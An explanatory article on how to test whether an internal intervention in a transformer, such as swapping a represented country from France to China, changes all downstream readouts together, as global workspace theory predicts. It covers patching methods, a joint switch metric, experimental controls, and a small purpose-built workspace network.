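# Testing whether one internal intervention changes all downstream readouts of a transformer together

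## What global access predicts about an intervention

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 as an account of consciousness. In this account, the mind consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel and a shared space with limited capacity. Most of what a process computes stays within that process. An item that enters the shared space becomes available to all the processes at once, so a person can talk about it, remember it, reason from it and act on it.

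Researchers now ask whether large language models contain anything that works this way. These models are easier to test than brains in one respect, because an experimenter can interrupt a model halfway through its computation, replace one concept with another and let the computation continue. If many later processes draw on that one concept, their results should change together. If each process has its own copy, or if the replacement affected only the last step before the output, only some results should change.

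### The theory and its four conditions

People recognise faces, parse sentences and keep their balance without being aware of how they do it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) start from this fact in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, they had earlier turned Baars's idea into a hypothesis about neurons. They treat conscious access as a function in which the brain temporarily selects one piece of information and sends it to all receiving processors, any of which can then act on it. For example, someone who smells smoke in the kitchen can use that same information to say so, connect the smell with the pan on the stove, and get up to look. Broadcast is the distribution of one content to many processors, and global access is the resulting availability of that content to all of them.

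Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on theories of this kind to assess AI systems. Two of those researchers returned to the subject in the 2026 commentary, where Butlin, Shiller and colleagues give the conditions for a global workspace in a slightly modified form:

- Modules: the system has several specialised subsystems that work in parallel, each capable of sophisticated work of its own.
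- Limited capacity: the subsystems connect to a workspace that holds little at a time, which creates a bottleneck and calls for selective attention.
- Broadcast: information in the workspace goes out to all the modules.
- Selection: what enters next depends on what the workspace already contains, so that the workspace can lead the modules through a complex task.

Broadcast is the condition that matters most to an experimenter who replaces a content and watches the consequences. Capacity, selection and ignition, which is neuroscientists' term for sudden all-or-none entry, have more to do with how a content enters the workspace. The condition about modules fits language models badly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the study of Anthropic's Claude models that prompted the commentary, offers no evidence of clearly separate modules.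 Butlin, Shiller and colleagues think such a model may instead consist of many circuits of varying complexity, connected to each other to varying degrees.

The theory describes something close to what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness in 1995. Block defined a mental state as access conscious when it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for the direct control of action, including speech. He contrasted this with phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in the state. Block worried that neuroscientists of the time were confusing the two. They relied on reports, so a participant who could say what had appeared on the screen counted as having seen it. But a person might forget an experience too quickly to report it, and then the experiment would measure access and miss the experience. Naccache and other researchers reply that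 access is all there is to consciousness.

Interventions on a language model give direct evidence only about access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how access relates to experience. Huang and Wang (2026) look for workspace functions in models that process both images and text. In a footnote to the title of their paper, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, they say they do not claim that these models have consciousness or subjective experience.

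### How a transformer passes information on

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each token position it maintains a long list of numbers, a vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

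$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, and the other terms are what each layer's attention module and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) have added. Because layers only add, what layer 10 wrote remains available to layer 40 unless something in between cancelled it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) concludes that any component can influence any later one, even many layers away.

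The MLP processes each position separately and often retrieves facts. Attention reads the residual stream only at the current and earlier tokens and copies information forward. A concept can therefore move up through the layers at its own position and reach later positions through attention. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate. Each word the model writes also joins the input for the next step, so changing one word can change the text after it.

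Everything a transformer represents, trivial or important, is on the residual stream, where every later component can read it. Which components do read a given content depends on what the model learned in training, so this access alone does not make the residual stream a global workspace. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) makes the same point about networks with a purpose-built workspace, arguing that the central claim of global workspace theory is about use, which the existence of a channel does not establish.

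A consumer is a later computation in the network that uses a given content, such as the one that looks up a country's capital. A readout is what the experimenter measures to see whether a consumer has changed. Consumers and readouts do not match one to one. Looking up a capital and looking up a language are different consumers, but an experimenter may measure both through the next token. A readout can also change even if no consumer uses the content, which is a standing problem with probes.

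### Patching, ablation, steering and probes

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation (the vector at some layer and position) with one from a run on another input, then letting the run continue. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. On the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model answers "Paris", and the experimenter stores its activations. On "The Colosseum is in", it answers "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the Paris answer in the new context. If the answer doesn't move, the relevant information was somewhere else. In practice, researchers repeat this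 over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Ablation removes an activation, or one direction in it, by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average, noise or a value from another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists all of these variants. If a task fails after ablation, the model needed something that passed through the ablated site. He and Wu object that the failure doesn't show what passed through, since a later component may have worked with the content or only forwarded an answer that an earlier component had already computed.

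Steering adds a concept's direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. This pushes the model towards the new concept but leaves the old one in place. A swap replaces the old concept's representation with the new one's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction, used to read a property from internal activations without changing them. For example, an experimenter might average the activations over many prompts that imply France, subtract the average over prompts about all countries, and check how far a new activation points in the resulting direction. A high value means that the information is present, but not that any later computation uses it.

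### Replacing France with China

Suppose a user writes to a travel assistant built on a language model: "We fly out on Monday. I want to see the Louvre and climb the Eiffel Tower." The message names no country, but most of what the model does next depends on the country, and somewhere in its middle layers it represents France. The experimenter replaces the representation of France with that of China at every token position across those layers, but leaves the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower in the prompt.

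| Readout | How the experimenter gets it | Before the swap | Predicted after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Has the model complete "The capital of the country is" | Paris | Beijing |
| Later inference | Asks which currency the traveller will need | euro | yuan |
| Report | Asks which country the model has in mind | France | China |
| Probe reading | Applies a country probe above the swapped layers | France | China |
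| Tool call | Lets the model query a weather service and inspects the country field | FR | CN |

The prediction follows from the assumption that everything in the table uses the same representation. If r is the representation of the country and x is the rest of what the model has read, then with global access each result is yᵢ = fᵢ(r, x), with the same r for every i. Replacing France with China therefore gives fᵢ(China, x) for every i. If each consumer instead has its own copy, the results are yᵢ = fᵢ(rᵢ, x), and replacing r₁ changes only y₁.

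The functions differ, so the new answers must differ too. A model that answered "China" to every question would fail the test, because its capital lookup would no longer work. The outcome is a coordinated switch if all the readouts that depend on the content change to reflect the new content in the same trials, and a partial effect if some change while others still reflect the old content.

An intervention can easily change some readouts and leave others as they were. For example, editing a late activation that already carries the answer "Paris" could change the next word to "Beijing" while the model still gave the currency as the euro. This also happens with readouts that one would expect to agree. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that largely separate internal directions change what a model says about its appetite for risk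 and how much risk it takes. If so, agreement between the two is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

Gurnee and colleagues carried out part of the France experiment on Claude. Their prompts named the country ("the capital of France is", and similar ones for language and continent). They applied the same swap to China for every prompt, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The swap was less reliable in a wider test of sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The right new answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words poorly. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the directions the method uses. Number words may fail because the model computes with small numbers elsewhere, or because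 the method finds the wrong directions for them; Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

That experiment varied the consumer but not the kind of readout, because every answer was a next token. It also counted each question separately, so it doesn't show how often the answers to all the questions about one country switched together.

### Which readouts have to change

The theory does not predict that every computation in the network will follow the swap. Dehaene and Naccache argue that automatic processes run without the workspace. In a language model, these might include making verbs agree with their subjects, closing brackets, and counting characters to break lines at the right width. The travel assistant should therefore still write correct English after the swap to China. If its grammar collapsed too, the likelier explanation would be general damage to the model.

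This exception matters little in the traditional form of the theory. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues explain that a computation may escape the workspace's direct influence, but it does so inside a module that has received the broadcast. A network without clear modules has no such boundary, so it is unclear what "all" includes.

The natural repair is to restrict the prediction to flexible uses, such as answering a new question or choosing a tool's argument, but this can easily become circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic when it does not depend on the representations that their method picks out. That definition may be useful for sorting tasks, but a test of global access cannot use it, because any readout that failed to change would then count as automatic, and no result could contradict the prediction. So the experimenter has to name the flexible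 tasks beforehand, on grounds other than the outcome of the swap. Gurnee and colleagues concede that intuition is not always a good guide to which tasks those are.

### When a change in every readout proves little

If the user wrote about the Forbidden City and the Great Wall instead, without any intervention on the model, all five readouts would show China. This would happen both in a model with a workspace and in one where five separate circuits each compute the country from the landmarks, because changing the input changes everything that depends on it.

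An internal intervention can have the same effect as changing the prompt. If the entire residual stream, at every position of an early layer, is replaced with the one from the Forbidden City prompt, all later layers compute exactly what they would have computed for that prompt. The swap from France to China is informative because it is narrow. It leaves the French landmarks available, so a consumer that uses them directly, without going through the shared representation, should keep answering for France. Depth also matters because some consumers will already have read the old content by the last layers. How strongly a coordinated switch supports global access therefore depends on the choice of layers and control interventions.

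Even a well-placed swap that changes all five readouts gives evidence about only one content. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model has a set of widely accessible representations from the stronger claim that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and how it acts on the rest of the network. For example, representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might each reach many consumers by separate routes and have little to do with one another. A workspace in the full sense of the theory also requires the unified stream and modules. Showing this would require the France result to recur with many other contents, and some evidence that those contents share the same mechanisms.

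## How to design and score the test

The travel assistant example has one swap and five readouts, and a single trial like that can mislead. A usable test needs many trials, a rule for counting them, and controls for the ways a network without global access could produce the same pattern. Researchers have published detailed advice on patching an activation and measuring one output, but there is no comparable standard for scoring several readouts of the same intervention together, so the design below is a proposal. It adds three steps to published methods: branching each run, scoring the readouts jointly, and comparing the intervention strengths at which each one changes.

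### One trial, step by step

1. Choose two contents, such as France and China, and write a prompt for each that differs in little else. The China prompt could read: "We fly out on Monday. I want to see the Forbidden City and climb the Great Wall."
2. Choose readouts that depend on the country (capital, currency, report, tool call) and some that do not, such as the day of departure and the name of the first sight on the user's list. Write down the expected answers in advance.
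3. Run both prompts without any intervention. Keep the pair only if the model answers every question correctly for both countries, and report how many pairs drop out.
4. Run the France prompt again. At one layer and one token position, replace the representation of France with that of China, then let the run continue to the end of the user's message.
5. Save the model's state at that point and continue from it separately for each question.
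6. Score each readout as new, old or other, and also record a continuous measure of how far it moved.

The prompts must match closely because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching traces whatever differs between them. If the China prompt were also written in Chinese, the patch could carry the language along with the country, and either could change the answer. The patch can also carry the capital if the model retrieves Beijing as soon as it processes the mention of the Great Wall. A later activation then contains both the country and its capital, so the next word can change without a new lookup. To avoid this, He and Wu choose donor inputs for which forwarding a ready answer would produce a different word from computing a new one.

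The branching in step 5 keeps the readouts from influencing each other. If the model answered all the questions in one reply, it might write "China" first and then choose the yuan based on that word, regardless of its internal state. With separate branches, every question starts from the same altered state, and no branch contains the answer to another question.

The model should still answer "the Louvre" when asked about the first sight, because the user's mention of it stays in the prompt. If the model answers "the Forbidden City", the swap has replaced more than the country.

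### Patching directions and metrics

Many patching studies compare a clean prompt, on which the model does the task, with a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour.

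These tests can give different results for the same component. Suppose the capital lookup works if it finds France in either the shared representation or the words "Eiffel Tower". Replacing the shared representation with one from a prompt about no particular country then changes nothing, because the words "Eiffel Tower" are enough. But inserting France into the neutral prompt does produce "Paris". Now suppose the weather query needs both a country and a date. Inserting France into a prompt that has neither produces no query, while removing France from the full prompt breaks the query. Patching in only one direction would miss one of these dependencies.

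A swap from France to China removes one value and inserts another, so a consumer with two sources receives conflicting information and may keep answering for France. Running the reverse swap and the two neutral versions helps show whether this has happened.

For the continuous measure, both Heimersheim and Nanda and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, favour the logit difference. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts all scores into probabilities. For the capital, the difference is D = logit(Beijing) − logit(Paris). Zhang and Nanda rescale it by the unpatched runs, which for readout i gives

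$$m_i = \frac{D_i^{\text{swap}} - D_i^{\text{France}}}{D_i^{\text{China}} - D_i^{\text{France}}}$$

An m of 0 means the swap did not move the readout, and 1 means it moved the readout as far as a real China prompt does. If D is −6 on the France prompt, +6 on the China prompt and +3 after the swap, then m is 9/12, or 0.75. The same rescaling works for the country field of a tool call and for a probe's value, so different kinds of readouts share one scale.

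Probabilities distort such comparisons. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities also can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found that a component that lowers the right answer's probability can go undetected when the corrupted prompt has already pushed that probability close to zero.

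The logit difference can also mislead. If the swap damages the model so badly that it gives every token the same logit, D rises from −6 to 0 and m reaches 0.5, even though the swap transferred no information about China. The experimenter therefore has to check that the logit for Beijing rose, and count a switch only when Beijing has the highest logit of all tokens.

A yes-or-no score loses information in the opposite way. A swap that moves D from −6 to −1 has a large effect, but the model still answers "Paris", so the score doesn't change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploring a network and accept discrete ones for confirming a hypothesis. A joint test needs discrete scores because coordination is a claim about which answers change in the same trial, and it needs continuous ones to show which readouts came close to changing.

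### The joint switch rate

Let sᵢₜ be 1 if readout i switches to the new content in trial t, and 0 otherwise. With k readouts and n trials, the joint switch rate is

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\prod_{i=1}^{k}s_{it}$$

The product is 1 only when all k readouts switch in the same trial.

Four readouts can each switch in 80 of 200 trials, or 40%, whether they switch together or independently. If they always switch together, they all switch in the same 80 trials, and J, the share of trials in which all four switch, is 40%. If they switch independently, J is 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, or about five trials out of 200. The success rate of about 40% that Gurnee and colleagues found at normal strength is consistent with either case.

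Coordinated and independent readouts are harder to tell apart when the swap nearly always works. If four readouts each switch in 95% of trials, their joint rate is 95% if they always switch together and 81% if they are independent, and these could easily be confused in a small study. When the rates are unequal, the joint rate J cannot exceed that of the least responsive readout. With rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, the maximum is 30% and independence predicts 9%. A joint rate of 25% would then be close to perfect coordination, even though it looks low on its own.

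A high joint rate can also arise without coordination, because some contents are easier to swap than others. Suppose each readout switches in 70% of trials for the half of the countries that are strongly represented, and in 10% for the other half, which are weakly represented. The average is still 40%. Within each group the four readouts are independent, so their joint rates are 0.7⁴ = 24% and 0.1⁴ = 0.01%. J for the whole study is then 12%, nearly five times the 2.6% we would get by assuming independence and using the average rate. If 40% of the countries always switched and the others never did, J would be 40%, the same as in a coordinated switch.

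Readouts might agree only because some swaps are easier than others, and Gurnee and colleagues' failures with weakly present concepts make this a realistic worry. To control for it, the experimenter compares trials that swap the same pair of concepts. For France and China, the experimenter writes many versions of the France prompt, takes the China activation from many donor prompts, and records which readouts switch in each trial. The experimenter then repeatedly shuffles each readout's results among these trials and recalculates J each time. Shuffling preserves how often each readout switches but removes any link between readouts within a trial. If the real J is well above the shuffled values, the readouts agree more than the ease of the swap explains.

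Some confounding can survive this procedure because the model may represent France more strongly under one wording than another. Results should therefore be shuffled only among trials in which the representation of France was about equally strong at the start. Contents that always switch or never switch add nothing to the comparison, since shuffling identical results changes nothing.

### Varying the strength

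The experimenter can avoid rates close to 0% or 100% by varying the strength of the swap. The altered activation is h + αδ, where h is the original activation, δ is the change that a full swap makes to it, and α is the strength of the swap (0 for no intervention, 1 for the full swap). Each readout has a crossover strength, the value of α at which the new answer overtakes the old one and D passes through zero.

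If the capital, the currency and the report all cross at strengths between 0.6 and 0.7, one change in the shared content probably drives them all. If the capital crosses at 0.4 and the currency at 1.6, a test only at full strength would record a partial effect. The two consumers may still read the same content but need different amounts of it, so this result doesn't establish that they use separate copies. Comparing results across trials is a better way to distinguish these cases. If the content is shared, a version of the prompt that needs an unusually strong swap to change the capital should also need a stronger swap to change the currency. Separate copies predict no such link once the experimenter has allowed for easy and hard contents as before.

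Later layers may also partly cancel the change before any consumer reads it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written. The researchers multiplied one layer's contribution by values from 0 to 2 and measured the next layer's response. The opposing response grew roughly in proportion to the contribution. The next layer cancelled almost the whole change along some directions and added to it along others. The opposition began to weaken once the contribution was more than doubled. The researchers suggest that this is why steering sometimes needs as much as ten times a feature's largest natural value, though they did not test that explanation.

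A sweep over intervention strengths can show no effect at the low end because the next layer erased the swap, even if every downstream consumer would have responded to it. Measuring how much of the added change, δ, remains a few layers later would distinguish erasure from insensitive consumers. Raising the strength may eventually produce an effect, but it also moves the activation further from anything the model produces naturally.

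### Writing once or at every site

In the travel example, the experimenter replaced France with China at every token position across the middle layers. This makes the swap more likely to work, but it also makes a coordinated switch weaker evidence that the network distributed the new content. If each consumer has its own copy of the country, the experimenter has changed every copy directly, so all the readouts switch together even though the network distributed nothing.

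Such a result still shows that the consumers share a format. If the currency and capital lookups used different codes for countries, one replacement vector could not change both. But global workspace theory also proposes that content is broadcast. To test this, the experimenter has to write the content once and let the network carry it to the consumers.

For a single-site test, the experimenter writes the representation of China into one layer at the last token of the user's message. The questions come later in the sequence, so this information can reach them only if attention copies it forward. If all the readouts switch, the network itself distributed the information.

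If the readouts don't switch, the result is harder to interpret, because the earlier tokens still represent France and a later layer can recompute the country from the mention of the Louvre. As a middle option, the experimenter can write China at every position of the message, at one layer only, and leave the question unchanged. This removes most of the copies of France, while attention still has to carry China from the message to the question.

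Writing at several sites can also have effects that no single site has. Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL while it answered factual prompts, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each MLP alone. The largest joint effect was 1.40 times the largest sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that the patched layers may block the old information from passing between them, or may together perform a computation that none performs alone. They advise trying single layers first, and this advice applies even more strongly to a joint test.

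Experimenters should choose the intervention site using one set of contents and score it on another. If they try forty layers and report the one with the highest joint switch rate, they will find some apparent coordination by chance.

### When the network repairs the damage

Another problem with ablation is that later layers can partly compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the original answer. In their examples, another attention layer slightly later in the model contributed more, which made up part of the loss. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it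 less. These effects were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A later layer may partly compensate for a removed one, so a layer that contributes 10 points to a logit may appear to contribute only 3. If this repair restored the model's answer about a country's capital but not its currency, one piece of information used for both answers would look like two. McGrath and colleagues measured only the effect on the next token, so they leave open whether the later layer also replaces the missing information for other parts of the network, which someone running a joint test would need to know.

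Later layers may compensate less for a swap than for an ablation because a swap supplies a complete alternative, but the experimenter has to check this. One way is to run the intervention twice. In the first run, later layers respond to the change, which gives the total effect. In the second, the experimenter holds later layers at their original outputs, which gives the direct effect of the altered component on the logits. A direct effect much larger than the total effect means later layers are counteracting the change.

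### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also change the right readouts for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a very small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its hidden units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

In their example this unit outputs 0 for every natural input of either class. The usual way to turn a B activation into an A activation is to add the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network answers "A", as intended, but only because of a unit that natural A inputs never activate. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation back into the range of natural A activations,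 the answer no longer changed.

Such side effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives the answer A until a context value reaches 0.75, then switches to a third class, C. Without the intervention, C would need a value above 1. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss this side effect. In the travel assistant, a strange activation might likewise leave the capital correct but break the tool call, which would look like a partial effect.

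Donor activations from real inputs are safer than invented ones. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". On intact sentences, the attention heads that copy the name gave Mary 0.58 of their attention on average. Adding random noise to the second "John" disrupted this mechanism as well as the information it uses, and the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to Mary and 0.21 to John. Replacing that "John" with "Mary" kept the heads working normally, but they attended to John instead.

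A swap can produce an unnatural activation even when the donor is real, because it combines parts of two activations. Grant and colleagues give the example of activations that fill a circle. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top gives a point outside the circle, √2 times the radius from the centre. The France swap similarly changes the country to China but leaves the Louvre in the message. Some of these unnatural combinations may be harmless, because later layers ignore many differences. Grant and colleagues advise experimenters to report how far their activations lie from natural ones and to repeat the intervention in different contexts. The experimenter could also compare the altered state with a natural prompt that has the same unusual combination, such as a visit to the replica of the Eiffel Tower in Hangzhou.

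Writing a random direction of the same size as the swap at the same site shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the readouts. This control is weak by itself because a random change will usually overlap little with what the consumers read. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64. Swapping Monday for Friday is a stricter control, because it should change the departure day and leave the country alone, while swapping France for China should do the reverse.

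He and Wu add two controls that should have no effect. One replaces a message with itself, and the other replaces a message where no later computation uses it, such as the top layer of a transformer at any token before the last. If either control changes an answer, the code has a mistake. To detect damage that the chosen questions miss, the experimenter can compare the model's full predictions on unrelated text with and without the swap.

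### Consumers too early and probes too close

A consumer that has already read a representation can't respond to a later change in it. McGrath and colleagues note that information flows only forwards in these networks, so a component that isn't downstream of an intervention keeps its old value. Suppose a swap at layer 20 changes every readout, while the same swap at layer 40 changes the report but leaves the capital as Paris. The most likely explanation is that the capital lookup reads the country somewhere between those layers. In that case, the partial effect at layer 40 isn't evidence against a shared content. Repeating the swap at many layers shows where each readout stops responding, and the joint test should use a layer before the earliest of those cutoffs.

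A probe's value can change even if no component of the network responds to the swap. If the probe measures the activation along a direction w, the swap changes its value from w·h to w·(h + δ), a difference of w·δ. Placing the probe several layers higher does not solve this, because layers add to the residual stream and δ may still be there. In the travel example, the probe above the swapped layers could read "China" for this reason alone.

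Reading the probe at a later token is better, since the written vector can't reach that token unless an attention head copies it. The experimenter can instead calculate w·δ and count only the change beyond it. If a probe passes neither check, the experimenter should report it separately and leave it out of the joint switch rate.

### Cutting the route to one consumer

None of the counts above rules out a chain, in which the model might use the country to find the capital, then use the capital to find the currency and fill in the tool call. Replacing France would then switch all of these together, even though only one consumer used the country directly.

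Path patching can test this. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a version in which the experimenter changes one attention head, holds the other heads at their original values, and saves what a chosen receiver would compute. In a final run, the experimenter sets only that receiver to its saved value. Any difference in the output is due to the head's effect on the receiver, excluding effects that pass through other heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends this to any set of routes. The method rewrites the network so that each component that reads a value gets its own copy of it. This leaves the computation the same but lets the experimenter change one copy without changing the others.

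In the travel assistant, the experimenter would replace France with China for every consumer, then restore France for the capital lookup only. If the country goes separately to each consumer, the capital returns to Paris while the currency stays the yuan and the tool call keeps "CN". If the currency and the tool call also return to their values for France, they depended on the capital. He and Wu use a related method in their small network, restoring only what one module looks up in its memory.

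Finding all the routes is difficult. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a model with two attention layers, in which two heads continue a phrase when it occurs a second time. They first made three claims about which routes those heads need. Tested one at a time, the claims accounted for 64%, 49% and 53% of the effect, but together they accounted for only 28%. Adding more routes raised the combined figure to 49%. If routes are this easy to miss in two layers, an experimenter working on a large model will often cut one route and find that the content arrives by another. The model then still gives Beijing as the capital, and the experimenter can't make the comparison.

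### What each outcome allows

| Outcome | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| After a single write, all country readouts switch in the same trials more often than shuffling predicts. The departure day stays the same, and cutting one route restores one readout. | The network distributes one content to several consumers. This is the strongest support for global access to that content. | Repeat with other contents. |
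| All country readouts switch after writing at every site, but only some after a single write. | The consumers share a format. Distribution from one event remains unproven. | Write at all message positions in one layer, and try earlier layers. |
| Each readout switches often, but the joint switch rate is no higher than after shuffling. | The consumers may use separate copies, or one content with independent noise in each consumer. | Compare the continuous scores within trials. |
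| Readouts cross over at different strengths, but the strengths rise and fall together across trials. | The consumers probably share a content and differ in sensitivity. | Measure each readout's response to natural prompts. |
| Only the next word switches. | The swap acted close to the output, or the other consumers had already read the old content. | Move the swap to earlier layers. |
| Only the probe changes. | The experimenter may have written along the probe's direction, or nothing uses the content. | Read the probe at a later token. |
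| Cutting the route to one consumer restores several readouts. | The consumers form a chain. | Find which of them uses the country directly. |
| The departure day changes too, or the answers fit neither country. | The swap damaged the model or carried more than the country. | Reduce the strength and use closer donor prompts. |
| Nothing changes. | The site may be wrong, the next layer may have erased the swap, or the consumers may have a second source. Global access remains possible. | Check whether the swap survives, then try other layers and positions. |

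## A built network in which one message reaches three receivers

A swap inside a pretrained transformer can fail for reasons unrelated to global access. The old content may reach a consumer by a second route, or a later layer may undo the change. He and Wu avoid much of this difficulty by building a network small enough that they can list every route between its parts. The network, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), is a language model with 6.9 million parameters. Its modules can exchange information only through a workspace, which the model has to learn to use.

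Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) had already trained networks with a workspace in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. Specialist modules competed to write into a few shared memory slots, and every module then received the slots' contents. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues wanted to know whether this improved performance, while He and Wu want to know what the modules do with the messages they receive.

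### Four modules and four rounds

Each input to AFGW describes four objects, four people and four locations in short sentences. Some sentences give the holder of an object ("The holder of football is Jeff."), and others give a person's location ("Jeff is in the room."). To answer the question "Where is the football?", the model has to find the holder and then that person's location.

One of the four modules reads only the sentences about holders, and another reads only those about locations. The remaining two read neither and only compete for the workspace. The network encodes every sentence separately, so the location module gets no information about who has the football unless the holder module sends it. The type of question determines which module produces the answer. For the football question, the holder module is the source and the location module is the receiver (previously called the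 consumer).

The modules go through four rounds, numbered 0 to 3, for each token of the answer. In each round:

1. Each reading module forms a query, which is a vector that determines which of its sentences it retrieves. The query depends on the question, the module's own state and the latest broadcast.
2. Each module updates its state and writes a message of 640 numbers.
3. The four messages compete with each other and with an empty option. A weighted mixture of them becomes the next broadcast, which every module receives.

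In symbols, the broadcast for round r + 1 is

$$b^{r+1} = \sum_{e} \pi_e^r\, p_e^r$$

where p is the message from module e and π is the weight that it wins in the competition. The messages of round 2 therefore arrive in round 3, when the receiver retrieves from its memory for the last time before it answers. Nothing reads the messages of round 3. The part of the network that chooses the output words has no direct access to the workspace, so a broadcast can affect the answer only through the receiver.

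He and Wu trained the model only on correct answers, without specifying which person it should identify along the way or what a message should contain. Their main results come from four copies, trained on two data sets with two sets of starting weights each. Together, these copies correctly answered 98% of 2,048 two-step questions about new worlds.

### Relay and recombination

The model could answer the football question correctly in two very different ways. In the first, which He and Wu call recombination, the source sends Jeff's name and the receiver looks it up in its own memory. Global workspace theory describes this kind of computation. In the second, which they call relay, the message already contains the answer "room", and the receiver only passes it on. Cutting the channel would make the model fail in either case.

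To separate the two, He and Wu replace the source's message in the original run with the message from a second input, the donor. They call this a transplant, and it is activation patching applied to a message. In the original sentences of their example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the donor's sentences, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Predicted answer |
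|---|---|
| Ignores it | room (where Jeff is in the original input) |
| Relays the donor's answer | kitchen (where Bill is in the donor input) |
| Combines it with its own memory | hospital (where Bill is in the original input) |

The last of these is the hybrid answer, which is correct for a world that combines the donor's holders with the original locations, but not for either input. A more ordinary donor would change the holder from Jeff to Bill and leave Bill in the hospital. Relay and recombination would then both predict "hospital", so the patch's result could not distinguish them.

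He and Wu checked the test on four small networks whose wiring determines whether the source or the receiver computes the answer. In two of them, only the source could compute it, and each network gave the donor's answer in all 1,024 cases. In the other two, the receiver had to look up the name in its own memory, and each network gave the hybrid answer in all 1,024 cases.

### How AFGW uses a message

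When He and Wu set every broadcast to zero, AFGW's accuracy fell by 69 to 78 points on two-step questions, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one kind of sentence. The missing information can't explain the whole loss on two-step questions, because the best possible guess from the question and the receiver's own memory would be right 46 to 53% of the time, while the models were right only 21 to 27% of the time. In four copies with less training, an average broadcast or one from an unrelated input lowered accuracy about as much as zero did. This suggests that the loss doesn't occur just because no input produces an all-zero broadcast.

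For the transplant, He and Wu replaced only the source's round 2 message, at the first token of the answer. The models then gave the hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. They gave the donor's answer in 1.0% and kept the original answer in 0.7%. Nothing changed when He and Wu replaced a message with itself or replaced the round 3 message, which no module reads.

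Most of the 640 numbers in a message are a blend of word vectors from the sentences the module has just retrieved. Transplanting only this part produced 1,741 hybrid answers, while transplanting only the rest produced 41. The message therefore seems to work mainly by carrying the holder's name.

The 97.2% is less surprising given that the holder module cannot read the locations and so had no easy way to send "kitchen". He and Wu therefore trained eight more models in which one module reads both kinds of sentence on two-step questions. That module is the source in four models and the receiver in the other four. All eight still gave the hybrid answer in about 97% of cases. In the four where the source could have computed the answer alone, He and Wu also changed the stored facts at test time. The answer followed the receiver's copy in 98% of the informative cases and the source's copy in under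 1%. This is better evidence that training favoured recombination, because the source could have relayed the answer instead.

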